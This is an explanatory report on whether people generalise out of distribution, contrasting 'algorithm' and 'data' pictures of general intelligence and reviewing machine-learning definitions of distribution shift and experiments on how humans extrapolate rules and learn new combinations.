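# Out-of-distribution generalisation in humans: how people learn abstract concepts from others and how rarely they generate new ones

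## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution generalisation means applying what was learned from some cases to cases unlike them. The phrase comes from machine learning, where the "distribution" is the range of examples a system trains on. An image classifier trained only on daylight photographs works out of distribution when it classifies pictures from a night camera. Psychologists study the same ability in people, mostly calling it transfer or analogy. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that people are good at it, and some treat it as the mark of general intelligence. Other AI researchers and some cognitive scientists doubt this. They think that people handle unfamiliar cases mainly by using abstract concepts learned from others, and that a single person seldom adds a new one.

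Suppose a volunteer is on her first day at a vaccination clinic. People arrive at 60 an hour. The registration desk can process 60 an hour, the one nurse can inject 40, and the exit desk can release 90. A crowd builds up, and the organisers want a second clerk at registration, but the volunteer tells them to find a second nurse. The line can move no faster than its slowest stage, which is min(60, 40, 90) = 40 people an hour. A second clerk would leave that rate at 40, while a second nurse would raise it to min(60, 80, 90) = 60. The volunteer has never run a clinic, but she knows what a bottleneck is because a teacher once explained it to her using a road that narrows from three lanes to one.

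### The argument and its two versions

The argument that generalises from cases like hers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People solve most unfamiliar problems by applying abstract concepts they already have.
2. They got most of those concepts from other people.
3. Individuals rarely generate new ones.
4. So nobody should deny that an AI system is general merely because it lacks an ability that most people seldom show.

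The premises are empirical, and the conclusion is about fair standards. The argument depends heavily on "most" and "rarely", but nobody has counted the unfamiliar problems that people meet. The opening premise also covers only problems people *solve*, which makes failures easy to leave out of the count. For example, someone at the clinic who had never heard of bottlenecks might have failed by hiring the clerk.

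Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is the main academic source for the premises about where concepts come from. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich (2023) argues that human brilliance comes from communities sharing information over generations, which gives individuals "thinking tools" such as counting systems and fractions. *Limits to Learning*, an essay by the LessWrong forum user tangerine, goes further, claiming that a person outside a counting culture would never think of counting to a hundred. It notes that Western Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years and got the Hindu-Arabic system from outside, through translations of Arabic texts. It also asks why Einstein never put wheels under his suitcase. These examples show that an idea can be simple once known and still hard to find. They are weak evidence about how *often* people find ideas, because tangerine chose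 them as cases where people had failed to do so.

The strong version of the claim is that people cannot generalise out of distribution, and the weak version is that they can but seldom do. People switch between the two. *Limits to Learning* takes the strong version when it calls humans "remarkably narrow". Its main test case is the moon landing, an apparent leap far outside anything humans had done. *Limits to Learning* argues that the astronauts trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, and that the engineers had the money to fail at building rockets until they had enough data to succeed. It also argues that people cherry-pick when they cite the moon landing and forget the Arctic expeditions that starved because they lacked the local Inuit's knowledge.

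Many cognitive scientists would reject the strong version outright. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024), Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues list robust handling of out-of-distribution data among the things at which humans excel, together with learning from few examples. But their explanation partly supports the other side. They write that people manage this largely because evolution, experience or both have given them strong common-sense expectations about how physical things and other people behave, and that people "seemingly" generalise beyond what they have observed. Both camps therefore agree that people bring many prior expectations to a new problem. They disagree about whether solving it with those expectations counts as out-of-distribution generalisation.

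The clinic example shows why this is hard to settle. The clinic is far outside the volunteer's training if that training was one story about a road, but it is just another instance if she learned the general idea of a bottleneck. If defenders of the strong version always choose the wider description, no case can count against it, which is a reason to distrust the strong version as stated. The weak version takes more work to test, because it requires measuring how often people with the right concept use it on a new kind of problem and how often people without the concept come up with it. The argument needs only the weak version, because its conclusion is about an ability that people *seldom show*, and it would be odd to demand of anyone an ability that people lacked altogether.

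### What the terms mean

**Generalisation** is using what one has learned from some cases to deal with new ones. Ilievski and colleagues separate it into three processes. In *abstraction*, a learner forms a general schema from particular instances, as when the volunteer, years ago, drew a rule about slowest stages from a story about traffic. In *extension*, she applies the schema unchanged to other situations it fits, such as another road or a drainpipe. In *analogy*, she adapts it to a setting with different parts, so that desks take the place of lanes. The premise about solving unfamiliar problems concerns extension and analogy. The premise about generating new concepts mostly concerns abstraction, which is why someone can be good at solving unfamiliar problems but rarely generate new concepts.

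An **abstract concept** is a mental representation of a property or relation that can apply to things with little surface resemblance. For example, *bottleneck* can apply to both a nurse with a syringe and a stretch of road. *Concepts*, by the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024), defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and can be recombined with others in deliberate thought. Sorting things into categories is not enough, because English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l* but may not have any representation of those sounds that they can think with. Many theorists also require concepts to meet the "generality constraint", under which anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must be able to think that Bryce loves Anji, and so on for every other individual they have a concept of.

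Shea also distinguishes a concept from a *conception*, the body of information a person uses to recognise and reason about the thing the concept refers to. Two people may both have the concept of a bottleneck, but one may associate it mainly with roads and bottles, and the other with the slowest step of any process. Both might define the word well, but only the second is likely to recognise a bottleneck in a clinic. Showing that people have a concept therefore does not show that they will apply it in new situations.

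**Social learning** is learning from other people by observation, instruction or language. The teacher's lesson about the road is an example, and so is much of the learning in psychology experiments. Nam and McClelland, in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, studied how adults learn an abstract reasoning task from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback. Someone who learns the task quickly shows an ability to generalise, but with the help of an explanation that another person wrote. Such experiments are common, and it is easy to credit the result entirely to the learner.

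**Individual invention** means reaching a solution or a concept without being shown or told it. Suppose the volunteer had never heard of bottlenecks and moved staff around at random until the crowd shrank. She would have invented a fix, though she might not know why it worked.

**Concept generation** is a stricter standard, which a person meets by forming an abstract concept that they did not already have and did not get from anyone else. The volunteer would meet it if, after moving staff around, she noticed that one stage had been holding up all the others, and then looked for such a stage in her kitchen and at the airport. The concept only has to be new to the person, so she would meet the standard even if millions of people had the idea before her. Concepts that are new to the world are much rarer.

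If a concept only has to be new to the person who forms it, small children may generate many. The LessWrong user TsviBT, in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, objects to measuring intelligence by the differences between people, and guesses that nearly all children have nearly all of what matters, since a child does so much in constructing its own world. This guess points to a weakness in the premise that individuals rarely generate concepts. Adults may seldom generate them because they did most of that work before they were five.

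A second distinction, between generating a concept and recombining old ones, is harder to draw. Anyone can form the idea of a thing that is red and smaller than a microwave oven, but nobody would call this new combination a discovery. Angular momentum, the quantity of rotation that a spinning body keeps unless something twists it, seems new in a deeper way. Yet it too developed gradually, and physicists worked on it in detail long before anyone had the modern vector notation for it. In one of Shea's examples, someone who is moving house starts to think about *things to sell at a garage sale*, a category put together for the occasion. If that counts, people generate concepts constantly, and the premise that they rarely do so is false. *Limits to Learning*, by contrast, describes even Einstein's theories as a recombination of Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations, Riemannian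 geometry and some experimental results. On that standard nobody generates anything, and the premise is trivially true. The premise is worth testing only on an intermediate standard, which counts a concept as new if a person could not have stated it beforehand by joining two or three old ones, and if it proves useful beyond the case that prompted it.

### Two pictures of general intelligence

The argument stems from a disagreement about what makes people general. In a LessWrong exchange on the question, recorded in *All of RohanS's Comments + Replies*, RohanS described playing noughts and crosses against o1, a model that OpenAI released in late 2024, and beating it repeatedly with the same moves in a single conversation. (Another user reported that a later model, o3-mini-high, blocked the trap.) 1a3orn was only mildly surprised, replying that people too combine very high performance in one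 domain with very low performance in an "easy" one, and suggested that "humans are general because of the data, not the algorithm".

The discussion that followed turned this into a pair of formulas, which are slogans and not equations to calculate with:

- general intelligence = (general learning algorithm) + (data)
- general intelligence = (learning algorithm) + (general data)

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a brain or a machine changes in response to experience, and the data are that experience. On the *algorithm picture*, the human brain has a special learning algorithm that lets people become competent at whatever they encounter, which is how a creature that evolved in Africa can walk on the moon. On the *data picture*, the algorithm is fairly ordinary, and people stand out because they learn from a broad range of data, especially from each other. On this view, the moon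 landing was the work of a civilisation that had rocket engineers with years of practice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, lean towards the algorithm picture. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts the power that lets humans walk on the moon as part of the neurological inheritance that separates them from mice. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and describes general intelligence as something a system either has or does not have. A milder version of this view appears in debates about forecasting. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that today's AI needs huge amounts of data, but predicts that AI systems with superhuman research skill would find an algorithm that needs far less.

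Henrich is the main inspiration for the data side. "We need the cultural knowledge", he told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Its profile of him gives the example of Sir John Franklin, the British explorer who died with 128 officers and crew after Arctic ice trapped them. Will_Pearson, whose question about the nature of human generality appears on LessWrong's *General Intelligence* page, leans towards the same view. He points out that people had the same brains throughout a long stone age, and that they now solve a far larger set of problems because of education and access to information. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human abilities grew rapidly once each generation could build on the progress of the one before, and that this did not require a sudden improvement in the individual learner.

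A mouse in a human household gets little out of human culture, which is the best evidence that the brain matters. The best evidence for the role of culture is that people with modern brains went for tens of thousands of years without algebra, although the algorithm side can reply that somebody's brain eventually had to produce it. These observations are compatible, and neither shows how much brain and culture each contribute. The extreme claims go further than either comparison supports. For example, *Limits to Learning* supposes that a cat's brain could probably be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set its synapses directly. Nobody can do that, and the essay offers no other evidence for the claim.

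### Why the conclusion can fail when the premises hold

On the data picture, people owe their range to what they absorbed, so it seems unfair to fault a machine for owing its range to the same thing. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, made a related argument in *Nature*. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argued that fair comparisons, free of bias in favour of humans, show that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. That claim is stronger than the conclusion here, which removes only one reason for withholding the word "general".

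An AI system might also fall short of people at things they do all the time, such as learning from a little new material and using it elsewhere. In Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, people and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) were given the same set of novel inputs. The people learned and generalised robustly, while the models, after further training on those inputs, largely failed to generalise. The result concerns one simple task and one way of teaching a model, so it cannot settle how AI compares with people overall. It does show how a model could fall short of people even when it isn't asked to generate a concept. The paper also gives some reason to question the premises, because the people who did best had formed efficient representations of the task for themselves.

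People can also have an ability that they rarely use. Someone who carries a calculator rarely does long division, but that doesn't mean she can't. People may rarely generate concepts because they can usually get a suitable one from a colleague or a book. If so, they can still generate concepts when no suitable one is available, and a machine without this ability differs from them in a way that everyday performance would not reveal.

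Finally, an ability can be rare in individuals but indispensable to the group. Every concept that people now learn from others had to start somewhere, even if, as Henrich argues, it started in a network of minds more than in any one of them. Will_Pearson infers that if the generality engineers can build consists in absorbing social information, it is not guaranteed to take a system beyond what society already knows. That may not matter to someone who measures generality against a typical person, who doesn't get beyond that knowledge either. But if the standard is a whole society, one can accept all three premises and still refuse to call a system general when it has absorbed every existing concept but cannot add one.

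## What counts as out of distribution for a person

The clinic was either far outside the volunteer's training or another instance of it, depending on how one described what she had learned. The machine learning definition of "out of distribution" leaves less room for choice. It works well when engineers know exactly what a system was trained on, but it works badly for people.

### The definition in machine learning

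A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible case, where a case is an input X and its correct answer Y. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls test cases in distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training cases, so that P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and out of distribution if the two distributions differ. The definition depends on the distribution a case comes from, so a new case can still be in distribution. For example, if someone shuffles a pile of photographs, trains a classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest, the test photographs are new to the classifier but in distribution.

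The probability of a case is the probability of its input X times the probability of its answer Y given that input: P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). Either factor can change. Suppose a greengrocer learns to judge avocados by skin colour, which she grades from 0 (bright green) to 10 (black). Most of her fruit falls between 3 and 7, and anything above 5 is ripe. Then a new supplier sends fruit graded 7 to 10. She has seldom seen skins so dark, but her rule still works. P(X) has changed while P(Y | X) has stayed the same, which researchers call a *covariate shift*.

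In a *concept shift*, P(Y | X) changes. If the supplier switches to Fuerte, a variety that stays green as it ripens, a skin graded 3 no longer means the fruit is hard. The greengrocer's rule now fails on fruit that looks familiar. She can't work this out from the skins, so somebody has to tell her or she has to squeeze a few. In a *label shift*, the mix of answers changes but each kind of fruit looks as it did before, as when the share of ripe avocados rises from 30% to 80% before a holiday. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" more broadly, to include new categories, such as a picture of a fox given to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs.

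*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, adds a second term, the "price of changing distributions", to a system's ordinary error. Classical learning theory deals with the ordinary error but does not settle the second term. Ilievski and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees success out of distribution in general. Anyone who succeeds has relied on something that stayed the same, as the greengrocer did with the dark fruit.

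New combinations of familiar parts are a special case. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, trained neural networks to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a description of each shape's position, size and colour. In each picture in one training set, one shape had its standard form while the other varied freely, so the network saw every version of each shape but never two non-standard ones together. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture, an ordinary network scored 0.95 on pictures like those in training but −0.50 over all combinations. A network with the correct way of combining shapes built in scored 0.95 over all combinations.

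Wiedemer and colleagues call a problem compositional only if every part covers the same range in training and in testing. If training leaves a gap in the middle of a part's range, the problem becomes interpolation, and if the gap is at the end, extrapolation. A new combination is usually also a shift in inputs, so *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies studies separately by type of generalisation and type of shift. This report gives combinations their own name because sceptics about human invention say that people do little but recombine.

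### Applying it to people

All of this assumes that somebody knows the training distribution. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that "there is no clear meaning to OOD stimuli in humans", because people learn from a lifetime of varied experience that nobody controlled or recorded. Even a complete record of that experience would leave out any expectations that evolution supplied.

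Xu and colleagues replace the missing distribution with a measure of difficulty. They used data from people who had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, under 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They converted each accuracy into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and computed

score = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for clean pictures) ÷ (standard deviation for clean pictures).

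The further the score falls below zero, the further out of distribution the pictures are. The scores formed four groups, and in the worst group people did no better than chance. The method puts blur and low contrast on one scale, which helps when comparing people's mistakes with a machine's.

Defining "out of distribution" as "hard for people" doesn't suit the question of how well people generalise. A familiar kind of task can still be hard for anyone, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head. It would also make the strong version of the claim, that people do badly out of distribution, nearly true by definition, whatever their abilities are.

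Machine learning now has a milder form of the same problem. Researchers used to test image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, because the classifiers had trained only on clean pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the huge collections of web images used for training today already contain such damage, so a good score may only show that a model has trained on it. They designed six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. To check that these were further from the training data, they compared image features and looked at how badly models did. They recognised that a high score could mean either that a model generalises well or that the test was never out of distribution.

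*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) uses the term "domain contamination" for one version of this problem, in which the training data lack the exact test picture but contain others in the same style. The same problem arises on a larger scale with people. A volunteer in a psychology experiment may never have seen a particular puzzle but may have worked through a whole book of similar ones.

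### Nearly every case is new

A test that ignores distributions and counts any case outside what a person has met before is far too weak, because it can include most ordinary events. Suppose a commuter's bus journey has 20 independent features, such as the temperature, the number of passengers and the driver's speed, and each has a 90% chance of falling within the range she is used to. The chance that all 20 are within range is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The other 88% of her journeys are outside her usual range in at least one way, and an average journey is outside it in two, yet she still gets to work. Real features are often correlated (buses are fuller when it rains), which raises the 12%, but adding more features to the description lowers it, to about 0.5% with 50 independent features.

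In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) proved the claim in their title for a common definition of interpolation. Under this definition, a new example counts as interpolation if it lies in the *convex hull* of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the dots. They cite a theorem about examples spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new example almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2) ÷ d training examples. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion.

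They found the same with real pictures. They took about a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and used a trained network to turn each image into 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so with 30 numbers nearly all of them counted as "extrapolation" even though nobody had deliberately shifted the distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data make this unavoidable. Any learner with rich inputs is normally outside the range of its past examples, so this can't be the achievement people have in mind when they praise human generalisation.

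Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the mathematics but disputed what it implied. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer and found that eight numbers, or even four, were enough to classify the images as well as before. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The same images can therefore be inside or outside the hull depending on how they are described. A test image's closeness to training images also predicted whether the network would classify it correctly, and did so better than whether the image was inside the hull. He tested only small networks and two simple image collections, so the results may not hold for every system.

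For people, the choice of description is even freer. Psychologists have long explained generalisation by similarity. Roger Shepard proposed a law that the chance of treating two things alike falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space". But he worked out the distances from how often people confused one thing with another, so the space already reflects how people generalise. In *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025) repeat a well-known complaint, which goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that similarity between any two things can be defined in endless ways. They think newer theories of how people pick out relevant similarities partly answer it. Those theories may eventually let researchers measure how far a clinic is from a road for a particular person, but for now researchers have to choose the relevant features and defend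 the choice.

### When nothing counts as new

The opposite mistake is to describe past experience so broadly that nothing falls outside it. In a March 2026 interview, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard said that language models combine what they trained on very well but do badly beyond it. But a model can join features that never occurred together in any training text. If those combinations count as inside the distribution, and the training texts include most of what people have written, it is hard to say what would count as outside. Saying after a failure that the model had left its distribution explains nothing unless one could have predicted the failure.

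Sceptics about people can do the same, by calling any success, like the volunteer's at the clinic, another instance of past training and saying that any failure was on a problem outside that training. Admirers of human generality can call every success a leap and blame every failure on tiredness or a badly worded question. Neither side risks being wrong, because each can explain any result.

I think the objection rules out this loose use of the term but not a stricter one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* shows why.

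In that 2025 paper, the models transformed short strings of letters. One rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end, so applying both in turn changes APPL to NCCY and then to CCYN. The researchers knew everything the models had trained on, so they could classify each test beforehand by whether its rules were identical to those in training, a new sequence of trained rules, only partly covered by training, or absent from it.

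Nobody can measure so exactly how far a problem is from a person's past experience. But an experimenter can specify in advance what the participants have learned and how the new problem differs, then compare people who know a concept with people who don't. If both groups do equally well, knowing the concept didn't help.

### A four-step scale

If we state what a person already knows, we can rank problems by how much she has to add to that knowledge to solve them. For example, a pupil might have learned to add in columns, and to divide with remainders by sharing out sweets, but never have heard of number bases or seen a shift rota.

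At step one she meets a new case for a method she knows, such as 75 + 48. She adds 5 + 8 to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1, then adds 7 + 4 + 1 to get 12, so the answer is 123. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so she has probably not practised this one, but she can use her method unchanged.

At step two she has to change one part of the method. Someone explains that in base nine the digits stop at 8 and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. Now 5 + 8 makes one nine and four, so she writes 4 and carries 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 makes one nine and three, so the answer is 134. (In base ten, this is 68 + 44 = 112.) This is a concept shift, because the marks "75 + 48" are the same as before but the right answer has changed. The explanation makes the test fair, because without it she would write 123 however good she was at generalising.

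The base-nine sum comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which used such sums to check whether language models could spot base-ten working presented as base nine. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found that as numbers grew longer, the accuracy of GPT-4, then a leading model, fell much more slowly in base ten than in other bases. It concluded that a model can combine reasoning and reciting to varying degrees. The pupil may also be doing some of each, since she knows 5 + 8 = 13 by heart and has to override it.

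At step three the pupil applies a concept she knows to a new kind of problem, without anyone telling her which concept to use. Suppose her mother works four days and then has two days off, and the pupil has to work out whether her mother will be working on day 100. The pattern repeats every six days, and 100 = 16 × 6 + 4, so day 100 is the fourth day of a cycle, which is a working day. When the pupil shared 100 sweets among six children, the answer was 16 each, with 4 left over, but here she needs only the remainder. The volunteer's use of the bottleneck idea also belongs at this step. A correct answer is weak evidence that the pupil applied the concept, though, because she could have counted the days on a calendar.

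Step four requires a concept that nobody gave her. Suppose someone who knows only Roman numerals invents place value, the idea that a symbol's value depends on its column. In Roman numerals, an X always stands for ten, even in XL, where the reader subtracts it from fifty. With place value, the 3 in 123 stands for three, but in 321 it stands for three hundred. The inventor also needs a sign for an empty column, or 103 would look like 13. With ten digits she can then write any whole number, whereas Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow. Place value also makes it possible to add 75 and 48 column by column. But nobody asks her for a new notation, and a merchant who can already work out that LXXV + XLVIII is CXXIII has no obvious reason to look for one.

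A problem's step depends on the solver's history. Anyone who adds 45 minutes to 30 minutes and gets an hour and a quarter has carried at sixty, and a pupil who notices this will find base nine less strange. Someone who had used a counting board, where a pebble's column determines its value, would be much closer to place value than someone who had only ever written numerals. An experimenter should therefore record the solver's history before seeing the answers. Otherwise, the experimenter can easily move a success down a step by deciding afterwards that the solver must have learned something relevant at school.

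### New to whom?

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a better-known ladder with four levels:

- *Absence of generalisation*: nothing about the task is uncertain, as with a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible move.
- *Local generalisation*: the system handles new cases from a known distribution, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs.
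- *Broad generalisation*: the system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen.
- *Extreme generalisation*: the system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only living things did this.

Chollet's levels describe the range of tasks that a whole system can handle, while the four steps describe what one person adds to solve one problem. Solving the rota problem resembles extreme generalisation, since the rota shares only an abstract feature with a bag of sweets, but a pupil who solves it has shown this only once, in one area of arithmetic. Ordinary addition may not involve generalisation in Chollet's sense. He denies that a sorting program with a proof of correctness "generalises" to new lists, and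 a pupil who carries out column addition faultlessly is much like that program. If she had worked out the method from examples, new sums would test whether she had generalised. The invention of place value has no level of its own, because Chollet's levels don't take account of where a system's concepts came from.

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by whom the situation is new to. *System-centric* generalisation requires only that the system has not met the situation before. In *developer-aware* generalisation, the situation must also be new to the system's developer, which rules out cases where an engineer foresaw the problem and built in the answer. According to Chollet, people do both, because they adapt quickly to situations that are new to them and can handle situations that no earlier human met in the course of evolution. Evolution takes the place of the developer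 here. By that standard even 75 + 48 counts as new, since written digits are far too recent to have shaped the brain much.

But the pupil's teachers and the writers of her textbooks may also count as her developers. They chose what she learned, and they knew that remainders are useful for more than sweets, because weekdays and clock hours repeat too. If they count, the base-nine sum and the rota are new to her but not to her developers, and only the original invention of place value was new to everyone. Whether culture counts as a developer matters more than the choice between scales, because the same performance is developer-aware generalisation if evolution was the only developer, but usually is not if culture was one as well. If a concept need only be new to the person who generates it, a child today who worked out place value without help would have generated one, even though every teacher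 in her school already knew it.

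## How far people extend a rule beyond the cases they learned it on

Different rules can fit every example a person has seen but give different predictions for a new one. Suppose a learner driver memorises how far a car travels while braking on a dry road: 6 metres from 20 mph, 13.5 metres from 30 mph and 24 metres from 40 mph. She is then asked to predict the distance from 80 mph. That speed is out of distribution because it is far outside the range she learned, and many curves that fit her three examples give different distances at 80 mph.

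### Three predictions for one car

In *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization*, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) propose that people generalise by comparing a new case with similar ones they remember, applying a simple rule, or applying an abstract rule.

A driver who goes by similarity predicts about 24 metres, because 40 mph is the closest speed she remembers. She might instead average her examples and give the closer ones more weight, but no weighted average of 6, 13.5 and 24 can exceed 24. (Closeness need not be physical. People represent pitch as something like a helix, so a note can sound close to the one an octave above it even though many other notes lie between them.)

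She might apply a simple rule and extend a straight line. Going from 30 to 40 mph added 10.5 metres, so she would predict that going from 40 to 80 mph adds four times as much, or 42 metres, for a total of 66 metres.

An abstract rule describes a relation that many different things share. For example, the area of a square room grows with the square of its side. A driver who recognises the same relation between speed and braking distance knows that doubling her speed multiplies the distance by four, so 24 metres becomes 96. This is correct because her examples all fit the approximate formula distance = 0.015 × speed². A straight-line estimate falls 30 metres short.

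But the straight line works for *thinking distance*, how far the car travels before the driver's foot reaches the brake. It is about 6 metres at 20 mph, 9 at 30 and 12 at 40. Extending the line gives 12 + 4 × 3 = 24 metres at 80 mph, which is correct, while quadrupling the 40 mph figure would give 48. A careful driver might notice that braking distances rise by more each time, but many curves do that, and she can't tell from the numbers alone which one to follow.

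Psychologists study such predictions in *function learning* experiments, where participants learn to predict one quantity from another and then get inputs from beyond the training range. According to Schulz (2019), Carroll ran the first of these studies in 1963 to show that people do more than repeat their response to the closest case they remember. Wu and colleagues say Carroll's work showed that people can predict outputs they have never seen, which the driver could not do by averaging old distances. They also cite experiments by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) and by Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004) as evidence that people strongly expect straight lines when they extrapolate. A driver who extrapolated this way would predict the right thinking distance but a dangerously short braking distance.

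With enough practice, people can learn almost any curve within the range they trained on, but they are less flexible outside it. A driver could therefore know every braking distance from 20 to 40 mph by heart and still underestimate the distance from 80 mph.

To explain both habits, researchers have turned to *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method that Lucas and colleagues applied to human function learning in 2015. It considers many possible functions at once and uses a "kernel" to set how much the output at one input should tell us about the output at another. A common kernel is

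k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² ÷ 2λ²),

where λ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. If λ is 10 mph, the kernel is 0.61 between 30 and 40 mph but only 0.0003 between 40 and 80. The driver's examples then tell her almost nothing about 80 mph, and her prediction returns to whatever she assumed before she saw any of them, with a wide margin of uncertainty. A linear kernel continues the trend instead, and researchers can add or multiply kernels to get both behaviours. Wu and colleagues report that the method accounts for many of the patterns in human data. But a modeller who includes a linear kernel has put the preference for straight lines in by hand, so the model's success does not explain where people get it.

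How far people should extend what they have learned also depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose a driving instructor gives 20, 25 and 30 mph as examples of good speeds for third gear. Beforehand, the driver thinks it equally likely that third gear suits 15 to 35 mph, which spans 20 mph, or 10 to 70 mph, which spans 60. If the instructor picked his examples from the true range, each one is three times as probable under the narrow range as under the wide one. The odds in favour of the narrow range are therefore 3 to 1 after one example and 3³ = 27 to 1 after three. The driver's estimate of the chance that third gear suits 45 mph falls from 1 in 4 after one example to 1 in 28 after three. If the speeds had instead come up at random and the instructor had only approved them, the examples would favour neither range.

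Wu and colleagues describe this preference for narrow hypotheses as part of a leading model of how people learn categories. They note that the model's assumption about how examples are chosen suits teaching. So someone who learns from a teacher may have good reason not to extend a rule very far, and an experimenter who picks a narrow set of examples may give participants the same reason.

### New combinations and the order of training

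Other experiments test people on new combinations of familiar parts. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) asked people to drag a pirate to the correct place in a circular arena. Each cue was a coloured shape, one of 25 combinations of five colours and five shapes. In the grid version, one feature determined the pirate's horizontal position and the other its vertical position. In the polar version, one determined the distance from the centre and the other the direction. Nobody told the participants that colour and shape worked separately.

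In each of 14 rounds, participants saw nine cues with feedback and then the other 16 without any. Some trained on one row of the grid followed by one column, so that only the colour or only the shape changed from one cue to the next. Others trained on the two diagonals, where both changed every time. The diagonals contained every colour and shape, so they were enough to work out all 25 positions. In a second experiment, everyone trained on a row and a column, but half the participants saw the cues in shuffled order.

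Among people who had learned the training cues, Dekker and colleagues counted someone as a generaliser if the correct rule plus some random error explained their test answers in the second half of the experiment better than guessing did. This standard is fairly lenient, because a participant could meet it and still miss some positions. The table shows the share who met it. In the polar version, a ring and a spoke replace the row and column.

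| Training cues | Order | Grid | Polar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column (first experiment) | One line, then the other | 73% | 84% |
| Two diagonals (first experiment) | One diagonal, then the other | 34% | 70% |
| Row and column (second experiment) | One line, then the other | 81% | 92% |
| Row and column (second experiment) | Shuffled | 60% | 80% |

Overall, 72% of these 478 people generalised, compared with 11% of the standard neural networks trained on the same task. The differences in the polar columns are less certain than those in the grid columns, because the polar counts alone fell just short of statistical significance.

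The order seems to have helped people notice what each feature did on its own. In a comparison of possible learning paths, 38% of participants were most likely to have gone through a stage where they had worked out only one of the two features. Dekker and colleagues then modified their network so that a connection opened only when an input and an output changed together. The modified network generalised far more often and mostly showed the same benefits from orderly training. It did much worse than people on the polar diagonals, so the modification is at best part of the explanation.

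Dekker and colleagues call this extrapolation and treat it as far transfer, which seems too strong because every colour and shape had appeared in training. By Wiedemer and colleagues' definition, it is compositional generalisation. It is a real ability, and many people showed it without instruction. On the grid, however, similar participants were more than twice as likely to generalise when the experimenters had arranged the examples well, which is a large part of what a good teacher does.

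### Rotated patterns

People sometimes learn a rule that works on every training case but differs from the one the experimenter had in mind. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found this in *Space as a scaffold for rotational generalisation of abstract concepts* (2024), where they taught people to sort four-item sequences into three categories. Each sequence traced a path on a 4 × 4 grid. For one group the grid was an area of the screen, where a star appeared in four places in turn. For others its axes were two visual features, such as colour and spikiness, or two properties of a sound.

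One category might consist of the steps north-east, west, south-east. Rotating this path by a quarter turn makes it north-west, south, north-east. After 120 training trials, participants had to classify rotated versions without feedback. This tested whether they would still recognise the patterns, as people recognise a teapot turned on its side.

Of the 51 people tested on the screen, 10 seemed to answer at random, and 35 of the other 41 recognised the rotated patterns. None of the 38 non-random participants who saw shapes recognised them, and neither did any of the 26 who heard sounds. The results were much the same when the researchers switched to a new pair of features, or to a circular layout in the group that saw stars.

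The people who failed had learned a shortcut. Suppose someone watches only the colour. As the original path goes right, left and right again, the colour alternates ABAB. On the rotated path, which goes left, stays in the same column and comes back, the colour follows ABBA. That pattern belonged to a different category during training, so she gives the wrong answer. She had no reason to watch the other feature, because colour alone had been enough to classify every training sequence correctly.

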